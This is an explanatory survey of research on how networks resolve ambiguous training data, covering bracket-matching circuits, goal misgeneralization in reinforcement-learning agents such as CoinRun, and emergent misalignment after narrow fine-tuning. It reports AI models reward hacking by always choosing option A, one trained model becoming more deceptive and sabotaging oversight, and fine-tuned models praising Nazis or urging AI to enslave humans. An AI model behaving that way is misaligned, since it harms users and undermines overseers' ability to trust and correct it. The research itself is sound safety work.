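Causal evidence can be more useful when researchers already know how a model solves a task. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted whether language models would answer unusual inputs correctly. One task asked a model whether a price lay between two limits, and the unusual version replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign. The researchers took the part of the model's internal state that represented a key step, such as the comparison with a limit, from the unusual question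 and copied it into the model while it answered a familiar one. If the model then gave the same answer it had given to the unusual question, it had probably used its normal method on that question, so they predicted that the answer was correct.

Across five tasks, the method improved the average score for predicting correctness by about 14% over earlier methods. But it needs the unusual question itself, so it can flag a likely mistake only after the input arrives.

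### Leftover shortcuts

Of the 30 one-layer bracket networks trained without weight decay, 18 accepted any unfamiliar sequence that began with an opening bracket. They did not use this shortcut on familiar sequences, where it would be right only 75% of the time because it accepts all the correct sequences but also half of the incorrect ones.

On the unfamiliar sequences, these networks scored about 55% because about 55% of those sequences began with a closing bracket. The score could be mistaken for random guessing, but the networks were applying the shortcut consistently.

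Many one-layer networks that ended up counting had gone through a stage with the same score, and copies saved during that stage did judge unfamiliar sequences by the first bracket. This supports Li and colleagues' view that the shortcut is left over from early training. On their account, the network later learned to override the shortcut on familiar inputs but still used it on unfamiliar ones.

Weight decay may remove such leftovers by shrinking weights that are no longer useful for the task. But it favoured nesting only in two-layer networks, so it doesn't push every network towards a single simplest rule. If weight decay favours whichever circuit is more efficient, the more efficient rule must depend on the network's depth. The heads that interfered with nesting became more common with weight decay, so they are probably not leftovers of the same kind.

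### Changing the odds without removing the ambiguity

Measurements inside trained networks can also suggest how to change the data. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, used the same bracket task and a measure of complexity from singular learning theory, the local learning coefficient $\lambda$. It is low when many small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. If two solutions $A$ and $B$ fit $n$ training examples equally well, a Bayesian learner favours $A$ by odds of roughly

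$$n^{\lambda_B-\lambda_A}.$$

With 200,000 examples, a difference of 0.5 gives odds of about 450 to 1. Ordinary training doesn't necessarily follow these odds, but Wang and Murfet expected networks to be less likely to learn a solution if it were made more complex.

They examined 30 trained networks and estimated how giving more weight to each training sequence would change $\lambda$. Sequences such as "(())))", which would nest properly without the last two brackets, raised $\lambda$ for networks that checked nesting. Other sequences had nearly equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and their running count of opening minus closing brackets was below zero more often than above it. These seemed to raise $\lambda$ for networks that counted. Both rules reject all of these sequences, so training data with more of them would still fit both rules.

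The researchers then trained 100 new networks on each version of the data. With the original data, average accuracy measured against the nesting rule was 31%. Adding sequences of the first kind lowered it to 0.4%, and all 100 networks learned to count. Adding the second kind raised it to 49.7%. Unexpectedly, these sequences did this by lowering $\lambda$ much more for nesting than for counting, rather than by making counting more complex.

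Examples that fit both rules still affected which one the networks learned, as the copied statements did in question formation. The measurements helped find such examples, but the researchers first needed networks they knew had learned each rule.

### What prediction requires

The same requirement limits Li and colleagues' method. They could link attention patterns to rules because they had trained hundreds of networks, knew how each one behaved on disambiguating inputs, and knew which rules to look for. Developers of large language models rarely have so many networks to compare, and Li and colleagues expect individual heads to matter less in larger models.

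Researchers who explain a network through a simplified version still need to compare the two on new inputs. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) trained two-layer transformers to match brackets, then cut the vectors that determine attention down to four dimensions. The simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original was almost always right, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. Another simplification made each position attend to just one other, and it did slightly better than the original on deeper nesting. Someone studying the first simplification could therefore underestimate how well the original generalizes, while someone studying the second could overestimate it.

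Later work on images also relies on comparing many networks. In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) extract the circuit that a classifier uses for each class of object. Their score is high if each class's circuit stays similar when the image style changes and differs from the circuits for other classes. Across 48 classifiers, rankings by this score and by accuracy on an unfamiliar style had a correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.58 for the best of three older measures based on internal activity. The mathematical guarantee assumes that more accurate classifiers have higher scores, which Banerjee and colleagues checked on classifiers whose accuracy they could measure. A high score doesn't identify the rule that a classifier uses.

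Predicting a network's rule from its internals would be most useful when researchers have no disambiguating inputs, since with such inputs they can test the network directly. But without them, researchers can't label a population of networks by the rule each one follows, so a predictor would have to carry over from a setting where they know the rules to one where they don't. Li and colleagues took a small step in this direction by testing their predictions on unseen combinations of depth and weight decay. The predictions remained better than chance, but the task and the two competing rules were the same.

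## When several goals earn the same reward

The networks in the grammar experiments learned from examples with correct answers. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns from the results of its own actions. It observes a situation, chooses an action and sometimes receives a reward, a number that training is designed to increase. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions.

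Let $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in situation $\theta$ under the designer's reward function $R$. If another reward function $R'$ pays the same amounts in every training situation, then

$$V^{R}(\pi;\theta)=V^{R'}(\pi;\theta)$$

for every policy and every training situation. An agent that pursues $R'$ will look just as good in training as one that pursues $R$, even if the two goals call for different actions elsewhere. The hierarchical and linear rules were tied in the same way on ambiguous questions.

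### Two definitions

Researchers call the resulting failure goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a case where an agent in a new environment still acts capably but appears to pursue a different goal, and so earns little reward.

To make "appears to pursue" precise, they compare two explanations of the agent's path through the environment, $\tau$. Either the agent is pursuing some goal $R$, or it is a mere device $d$ that reacts to each observation without a goal. With a prior probability $\eta$ for each goal and each device, the two explanations give the path the probabilities

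$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

The behaviour counts as goal misgeneralization if the reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average. The team checked this on paths they had constructed in a small grid. Paths that led straight to the goal's former location had a probability above 99.9% of being goal-directed, compared with 7% for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route. In large environments, the sums quickly become too big to compute.

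*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) defines the term in a way that also covers systems trained without rewards. A system is capable of a task if a little tuning would make it perform the task well. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already performs the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system in a new setting is capable of the intended task but behaves consistently with some other goal instead. The definition doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

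Both definitions exclude failures caused by a badly chosen reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a well-known example from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Designers assumed that a high score would reflect finishing the race, but the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets whenever they reappeared. It never finished the course, yet it scored about 20% more than human players on average. This failure came from the reward, which was higher for the unintended behaviour. In goal misgeneralization, the reward is correct, but the agent earns little of it once the situation changes.

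Loss of competence is another kind of failure. When Shah and colleagues turned one agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. An agent like this can cause accidents, but one that keeps its skills can use them to bring about much worse outcomes than standing still would.

### A coin at the end of the level

The standard example is CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. The agent starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles and monsters to a single coin at the far right. Only the coin brings a reward. "Reach the coin" and "go to the right end" therefore require the same actions as long as the coin is at the right end.

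| | Question formation | CoinRun |
|---|---|---|
| Intended rule or goal | move the main clause's auxiliary | reach the coin |
| Competing rule or goal | move the first auxiliary | go to the right end |
| Ambiguous example | "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait." | coin at the right end |
| Disambiguating example | "My walrus who doesn't sing does move." | coin somewhere else |
| What the competitor does there | moves *doesn't* | runs past the coin |

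Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels, each with the coin at the right end. The agents were convolutional networks, a type designed for images, rather than transformers. In the test levels, the coin was in a random place the agent could reach. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin.

Scores are harder to interpret here than in question formation, where the linear rule gets 0%, because an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that a standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a program that chose randomly among rightward moves collected it in 55.50%. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten seeds, and their agents earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible,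 which confirms that they weren't aiming for it.

A few disambiguating levels made a large difference, as disambiguating sentences did in question formation. Langosco and colleagues found that agents missed the coin far less often when its position was random in 2% of the training levels. In Shah and colleagues' version, agents trained with coins at varying positions in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in it.

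Small variations don't always help this much. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, the agent was a mouse that had to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and the agent learned to go to the corner. When the team instead placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the agent still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

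### How a proxy goal can win

A proxy goal is an unintended goal that agrees with the intended one throughout training. In CoinRun, "go to the right end" is one possible proxy and "go to the wall" is another, because each training level has a wall at its right end. Langosco and colleagues separated the two by making the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right.

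The agent also contained a critic, a component that estimates how much reward is still to come and guides the training of the policy. Its estimate was highest when the agent was touching the wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different proxies from the same rewards, so a policy might not pursue the right goal even if its critic had learned it.

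The team expects agents to learn a proxy goal when the proxy relies on simpler features than the intended goal or provides more frequent feedback. Their example is a maze where agents earn a reward only for opening chests, and opening each chest uses up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it could never use.

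Training can also widen an early lead. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse an idealized agent that mixes several fixed policies. It follows policy $i$ with probability $w_i=e^{\eta_i}/\sum_j e^{\eta_j}$, and training adjusts only the numbers $\eta_i$. If policy $i$ earns $r_i$ on average and the whole mixture earns $\bar r$, then

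$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt}=w_i\,(r_i-\bar r).$$

For two policies $i$ and $j$ that both earn the highest reward $r^*$, subtracting their equations gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{w_i}{w_j}=(w_i-w_j)(r^*-\bar r).$$

This is positive if policy $i$ is the likelier one and the mixture still includes policies that earn less. The likelier policy then becomes even more likely relative to the other, although both earn the same reward. An untrained CoinRun agent is probably more likely to run right than to head for the coin, so the same effect could favour running right, the proxy. But real training also changes the policies themselves, which this analysis leaves out.

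### Following a bad guide

Shah and colleagues collected further examples, including one that nobody had designed to show the problem. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed each time. During training, it sometimes had a partner that visited them in the correct order. The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the order after the partner left.

The team then gave the agent a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed this partner too, lost reward at one sphere after another and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. It received its past rewards as an input, so it had the information it needed to stop following. But in training, following the partner had always led to the right spheres. Training had also included the extra task of predicting the partner's position, which may have made following easier to learn.

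Their example with a language model involved no reward. They gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights, a prompt with ten sample dialogues about arithmetic. In each, a computer asked for the values of exactly two unknowns and then evaluated an expression such as $q+f$. The samples fit both "ask for every unknown" and "ask at least one question before answering".

Gopher behaved correctly when an expression had one or three unknowns. When there were none, it asked needless questions, such as "What's 6?" when given 6 + 2, although the prompt described a computer that gives the answer once it knows all the values. Gopher dates from 2021, so this result is weak evidence of how current models would respond to the same prompt.

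An agent can also learn a proxy when the training data favour the intended goal. In a grid game, agents gained reward for collecting apples, lost reward when monsters caught them, and could pick up shields for protection. Agents trained on 25-step games almost always had monsters around them. In 200-step games, they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, at the expense of apples. Their training had rewarded apples and never shields, so the data distinguished the two goals, but preferring shields had lost them little reward. Agents trained on 100-step games behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step games.

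### Colour, shape and the random seed

In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which suggests it had learned to look for colour rather than shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) points out a problem with this test. The game shrinks each picture before the agent receives it, which made the line vanish about half the time but the gem only about 20% of the time.

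They built a simpler maze in which both objects stayed visible. Training took about 40 minutes per agent instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them in more than 10 million games. In the first experiment, they trained 100 agents to find a yellow line, varying only the random seed. Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as before. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem. Most found their way through the maze equally well in either case.

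The explanation seems to lie in how a computer stores colours. An image consists of three channels, for red, green and blue, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent can find a yellow line in either of these channels, and nothing in training favours one over the other. On a black background, the objects appear as follows:

| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line, the training goal | visible | visible |
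| Yellow gem | visible | visible |
| Red line | visible | invisible |
| Green line | invisible | visible |

An agent that uses the green channel can't detect a red line, so it goes to the gem and appears to choose by colour. If the choice is between a green line and the gem, it can detect both and may go to the line, as if choosing by shape. An agent that uses the red channel does the opposite in each case. Neither "colour" nor "shape" describes what these agents learned. Similarly, some of the networks trained on speech to children didn't fit the linear or the hierarchical rule.

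To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, though many had no strong preference. How strongly an agent preferred green accounted for 56% of the variation in its choices between the yellow gem and the red line. A red line is visible in only one channel, so agents trained to find one should have had no such choice to make. Yet when offered a yellow line and a red gem, they also split about evenly, which the researchers could not explain.

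Of 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Someone who trained a few dozen agents would probably never see this behaviour. A single test can also hide differences between seeds. In the first experiment, the agents mostly agreed about the red line and disagreed about the green one.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more than colour. They trained 108 agents to find objects such as red crosses and black rings, most of them in two stages with a different object in each. They then recorded which object each agent went to first for 276 pairs. The choices were coherent enough that a single score for each object correctly predicted an agent's more frequent choice for about 90% of the pairs not used to calculate the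 scores.

Their model of these scores gives each feature its own learning speed. In a simplified version, let $a$ be the speed for shapes and $b$ the speed for colours. Training an agent to find a red cross then gives crosses of other colours a share

$$\frac{a^2}{a^2+b^2}$$

of the red cross's value, and gives other red objects the remaining share. If $a$ is twice $b$, the shares are 80% and 20%. The full model also lets training on one feature change the value of another.

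Features that an agent learned to value in the first stage also kept some of their value after the second, even if the second goal didn't have them. Brown and Young trained only one seed for each sequence of goals, so some of the differences between agents may be due to chance.

### When the right answer is always A

Transformers trained by reward can make the same kind of mistake. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) rewarded language models for correct answers to 1,266 multiple-choice maths questions. In one version of the training data, the correct option was always A, so solving the problem and choosing A earned the same reward.

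The researchers then tested the models on 135 questions with the correct option in a random position. A Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right, about what guessing would get. The same model trained with shuffled options got about 67% right. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems, but size didn't guarantee this, since the accuracy of a Llama model with 8 billion weights fell from 82% to 31%.

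Some models worked out the right number in their written reasoning and then chose A anyway. This fits Shah and colleagues' definition well, because the models still show the ability while their answers follow the proxy. How often this happened depends on the measure. For the 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, an automatic check found the correct number in 19% of answers, and a language model acting as judge found it in 66%. Another 200 training steps with shuffled options restored some models but left others favouring A.

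### Training where the agent falls furthest short

If rare disambiguating levels can correct a proxy goal, a training program could look for them and use them more often. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, do this with regret, the difference between the best possible reward on a level and what the agent earns there:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

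If the best policy would earn 1 on a level and the agent earns 0.2, its regret is 0.8. Regret is more useful than low reward for choosing levels, because an unsolvable level gives every agent a low reward but no regret.

The objective in ordinary training is the average reward over a fixed set of levels. Suppose that a share $\alpha$ of these levels are disambiguating and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly earns full reward on the other levels, so its average is at most $\alpha$ below the best possible. If $\alpha=0.01$ and training stops within 0.01 of the best average, the result may therefore be an agent that pursues the proxy. The theorem shows only that this can happen.

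Minimax-regret training instead has an adversary that chooses the levels with the highest regret, while the agent learns to reduce it. The theory assumes that the policy can recognize each level, so some policy has zero regret on all of them. Any policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum therefore has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every level. Such a policy can't ignore the cheese on rare levels, because the adversary would choose those levels.

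In practice, the adversary keeps a collection of levels with high estimated regret and replays them. A more advanced version also slightly alters these levels to make new ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both versions in three mazes, varying the share of disambiguating levels from 0.001% to 10%.

With ordinary training, agents pursued the proxy until the share of disambiguating levels reached about 10% in two of the mazes and 1% in the third, so the 2% that was enough in CoinRun is not a general threshold. The adversaries usually chose disambiguating levels much more often than those levels occurred in the original mixture. In the maze with cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods led to the right goal when these levels made up 1% of the mixture, and some did so with fewer. When the more advanced adversary could calculate the best possible reward exactly, it succeeded in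 every maze at every share above zero.

It usually has to estimate that reward from the best result so far. This worked badly with keys and chests, where the more advanced adversary did worse than ordinary training. Agents rarely earned a high reward on levels with few chests, so the best result so far was low and the estimated regret was small. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) introduced an estimate that identified difficult levels better than earlier estimates did, especially when combined with a method that builds levels step by step. Its experiments tested general performance rather than proxy goals.

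The method also needs a correct reward on the disambiguating levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state this assumption and acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in these unusual cases. If a designer had rewarded reaching the right end of each CoinRun level, an agent that ignored the coin would incur no regret when the coin was moved. The adversary must also be able to produce disambiguating levels. When the original mixture had none, the method could work only if its changes to levels could create them.

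### Asking for help

An agent that can't train on the new situation might still ask someone what to do. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun. The mentor was a second agent trained with coins in random places. The first agent asked for the mentor's action whenever it was unsure of its own, for example when no action had a high probability.

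Help always improved the results, but the agent usually asked for it late, at the right-hand wall after passing the coin, and rarely at the coin itself. This makes sense if the agent's goal was to go right, since a coin in the middle of the level gave it no reason to ask for help.

The team then used a program to detect unusual observations, either in the images or in the agent's internal representation of them. This worked better than asking for help when the agent was unsure, but so did asking at random moments, which did about as well as the best version of the detector. Random requests at least brought some help early in the level.

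To find out why, the researchers trained two programs to decide when to ask, this time on the test levels. The program that received the images asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that received the agent's internal representation asked 6.1% of the time with the coin and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges. The agent's representation therefore does not seem to include the coin. Warstadt and colleagues found language models that could recognize a feature without preferring it, but this agent may not represent the feature at all, in which case a method based on its internal state could not detect the coin.

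*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand control to an expert, using more than 2,600 policies in 19 environments. No method was consistently the best, and all fell far short of the best possible results.

Theoretical work is more encouraging. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) describes an agent that should eventually avoid disaster almost as well as its mentor while asking for help less and less often. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this to a guarantee of high reward in settings where some mistakes can't be undone. The approach uses a measure of how similar two situations are. In CoinRun, that measure would have to classify a level with a moved coin as unfamiliar, and the agent's own representation apparently doesn't do this.

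### Keeping several goals in play

Shah and colleagues suggest that a system could also keep all the functions that fit its training data, rather than settle on one goal during training, and defer to people when those functions disagree. If it acted only when they all agreed, though, it might ask for help all the time.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) describes a method of this kind for classifying images. If every cow in the training pictures stands on grass and every camel on sand, one classifier can learn to recognize the animal and another the background. A single labelled picture of a cow in the desert then shows which classifier to use.

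Armstrong and colleagues applied the idea to CoinRun with their company's proprietary algorithm. It collected images from 50 levels with moved coins, without any rewards, and compared them with rewarded and unrewarded images from training. It then produced two candidate goals, corresponding to reaching the coin and reaching the right end of the level. An agent trained to pursue the average of these goals collected the coin in 65.42% of test levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent.

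The algorithm could also show a person one typical image for each candidate goal and ask which goal was right. After this single choice and some further training on the chosen goal, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels and turned back for coins it had passed. The person supplied only one bit of information, but the algorithm first needed levels in which achieving one goal did not mean achieving the other.

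## When fine-tuning data fit a narrow and a broad lesson

Developers often fine-tune a language model on answers to a single kind of question. If every answer contains bad advice about car maintenance, the data fit both the narrow lesson "give bad advice about cars" and the broad lesson "be harmful". A model that learned either lesson would give bad advice about brakes and engine oil, but only a model that learned the broad one would also give harmful answers on other subjects.

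In *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), OpenAI fine-tuned its model GPT-4o on such examples. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, the original model suggested freelance work and selling valuables, while the fine-tuned model's list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad examples.

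### Insecure code

Researchers first reported the effect in February 2025, in experiments with computer code. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, gives a fuller account. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained an unexplained security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new programming tasks.

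The team also asked the model eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second language model scored the answers for harm, and the team discarded incoherent ones. About 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. Some called for AI to enslave humans, and others praised Nazi ideology. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

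Several control experiments narrowed down the cause.

| Fine-tuning data | Result on unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, without explanation | about 20% misaligned answers |
| Secure code | no similar misalignment |
| The same insecure code, with users asking for it, for example to teach security | no similar misalignment |
| Compliance with harmful requests | no similar misalignment, though the model complied with harmful requests |

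The control in which users asked for insecure code is the most informative, because only the requests changed. Betley and colleagues suggest that the result depends on the intent the assistant seems to have when it writes the code. An anonymous referee gives a simpler reading in the paper's *Peer Review File*: the harmless context in the request dominates the model's behaviour. On either reading, the new requests make a third lesson available, "do what the user asks", which fits all the examples and matches how the original model already behaves.

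Even the broad lesson remains partly tied to the format of the training data. In another experiment, the team had a model continue number sequences under an instruction to be evil, then deleted the instruction and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the sequences, which often contained numbers such as 666 and 911. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers mainly when a question was formatted like the training data. Models fine-tuned on insecure code, including models that had seemed unaffected, also gave more misaligned answers when they had to answer inside a Python template.

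To test whether fine-tuning merely undoes the training that makes a chatbot polite and safe, Betley and colleagues repeated the experiment on a version of Qwen2.5-Coder, a model from Alibaba, that had only been pretrained. This version answered every question with code, so they embedded the questions in a programming task. The pretrained model gave misaligned answers more often than the chat version did, although harmful answers were hard to tell apart from merely insecure code in this setting.

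They also tested the chat version every ten training steps, using five seeds. Its coding began to change before step 40. At step 40, its misalignment became distinguishable from the results with secure code, and both changes continued afterwards. Stopping early would therefore not have left a model that had learned only the narrow lesson.

### Bad advice in many subjects

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied when emergent misalignment occurs and what happens inside the model. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and produced a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each. Fine-tuning on wrong answers in any subject caused emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on correct answers did not. Subtle errors caused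 slightly more of it than obvious ones.

All of these wrong answers came from a model told to be wrong, so fine-tuning might have recovered the hidden instruction from many small details in the text. Reinforcement learning is a stronger test because the reward for each answer is only one number. The team trained o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. Broad misalignment appeared here too, especially in a version without safety training. Wang and colleagues infer that the broad solution is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes took on another character, such as a "bad boy persona".

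Some bad training data have narrower effects. A model that the team trained to exploit flaws in the scoring of real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. Training on wrong answers written by people caused broad misalignment only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent.

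To look inside GPT-4o, the team used a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates an internal vector $x$ as a combination of learned directions $d_i$:

$$x\approx\sum_i a_i d_i.$$

Training keeps most of the $a_i$ at zero for any one input, so each direction $d_i$, or feature, often corresponds to something a person can recognize. From 2.1 million features, the researchers selected the 1,000 whose activity had increased most after fine-tuning. They then added multiples of each $d_i$ to the model's vectors and observed its answers.

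Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest, which the team called the "toxic persona", is active in ordinary text mainly on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced misalignment, nearly eliminating it after training on insecure code but having a smaller effect after training on bad legal advice.

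*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in four other models with public weights. Amplifying single features in the original models raised the misalignment rate to as much as 62%. The researchers searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts the relevant directions before any harmful fine-tuning, which makes it less likely that the persona is only a by-product of that training.

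### How robust is the effect?

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate of emergent misalignment shifts substantially with the judge or threshold, even when the answers are identical, and that the usual score doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. The referees of the *Nature* paper had similar concerns. One noted that most models other than GPT-4o scored about 3% or less on a further set of questions fixed in advance. The reply to the referees reported a much higher rate for GPT-4.1 on these questions.

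How models recover from misalignment is also in dispute. OpenAI took the model fine-tuned on insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 30 steps, or 120 examples, its misalignment had fallen to 0%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found an equally rapid recovery in its own experiments, but traced most of it to a difference in the length of the training answers. Once the lengths matched, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Superficial features of the data can therefore affect how permanent the broad lesson seems, though these experiments do not show that length explains OpenAI's result.

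### Why the narrow lesson is harder to learn

The persona features suggest how a model can become broadly harmful, but not why it learns this instead of the narrow lesson. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, tried to find out why by forcing a model to learn only the narrow lesson. They first used ordinary fine-tuning to train a 48-layer chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

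Adding good advice on other subjects should in theory prevent broad misalignment, since these examples contradict the broad lesson "be harmful". But the model still became broadly misaligned when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data. When it made up about a twelfth, the broad misalignment disappeared, but the model also gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

The team succeeded with a penalty for drifting from the original model. If $p$ is the original model's probability for each possible next token $w$ and $q$ is the fine-tuned model's, one common measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

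$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_w p(w)\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}.$$

The penalty is zero when the two models agree. If the original model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the fine-tuned model gives each 0.5, the penalty is about 0.37. The researchers calculated it only on advice outside medicine, so fine-tuning could still change the model's medical answers. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

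With a weak penalty, some models scored 0% on general misalignment but became broadly misaligned when the team scaled up the changes fine-tuning had made. These models had learned the broad lesson too weakly for it to appear in their answers. The team therefore compared only models whose misalignment stayed narrow under this test.

For the comparison, the researchers restricted fine-tuning to one layer. They either added a single vector there or used low-rank adapters, small matrices that change a layer's output while the original weights stay fixed. They then measured three things:

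| Test | Narrow solution | Broad solution |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the bad medical advice, at the best scale | higher | lower |
| Size of the change at that scale | usually larger | usually smaller |
| Rise in loss after adding noise | faster | slower |

To add noise, they replaced the learned change $x$ with

$$x'=\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x+\varepsilon y,$$

where $y$ is a random change at right angles to $x$. With $\varepsilon=0.6$, for example, 80% of the original change remains. The loss rose faster for the narrow solution at every noise level. When the researchers removed the KL penalty and continued training, the narrow solution turned back into the broad one.

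The lower loss is surprising. If both lessons lead to bad medical advice, we would expect them to fit the medical examples equally well. In a discussion below the article, one of the researchers suggests that the narrow solution requires the model to detect whether each question is medical, and that mistakes in doing so raise the loss sharply.

Suppose that the broad model gives every training answer a probability of 0.5. Its loss is then $\log(1/0.5)$, or 0.69. Suppose that the narrow model gives 95% of the answers a probability of 0.6, but misjudges the other 5% and gives them 0.001. Its average probability is higher, at 0.57, but its loss is

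$$0.95\log\frac{1}{0.6}+0.05\log\frac{1}{0.001}\approx0.83.$$

Another participant objected that language models are very good at recognizing medical questions, so such mistakes should be rare. The researchers had not yet tested the explanation. Someone also pointed out that the bad advice came from a model given a short instruction to answer in subtly harmful ways, and that learning such an instruction may be simpler than learning when to apply it. Wang and colleagues' experiments with rewards suggest that this is not the full explanation, because broad misalignment also appeared when there were no such answers to imitate.

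The three tests concern one layer of one model, and training that changes the whole network might find a better narrow solution. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for alternatives by varying the learning schedule. They found no strong run with better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. They could also predict how well aligned a model's answers to particular questions would be after fine-tuning, using only its internal activity on those questions beforehand. So what a model learned earlier seems to affect which of its answers the broad lesson changes.

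### Old names for birds

Broad lessons can be harmless. Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025), in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which a user asks for a bird species and the assistant gives a 19th-century name that is no longer used. The model then behaved as if it were living in the 19th century. It said the US has 38 states and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

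Their explanation compares three hypotheses about the assistant. It may be a modern assistant ($M$), have a 19th-century persona on every subject ($B$, for broad), or have that persona only when the subject is birds ($N$, for narrow). The training data $D$ are strong evidence against $M$. If a modern assistant would give an old name 1% of the time and the persona would give it 50% of the time, 208 independent examples favour the persona by a factor of $50^{208}$, which outweighs almost any prior preference for $M$.

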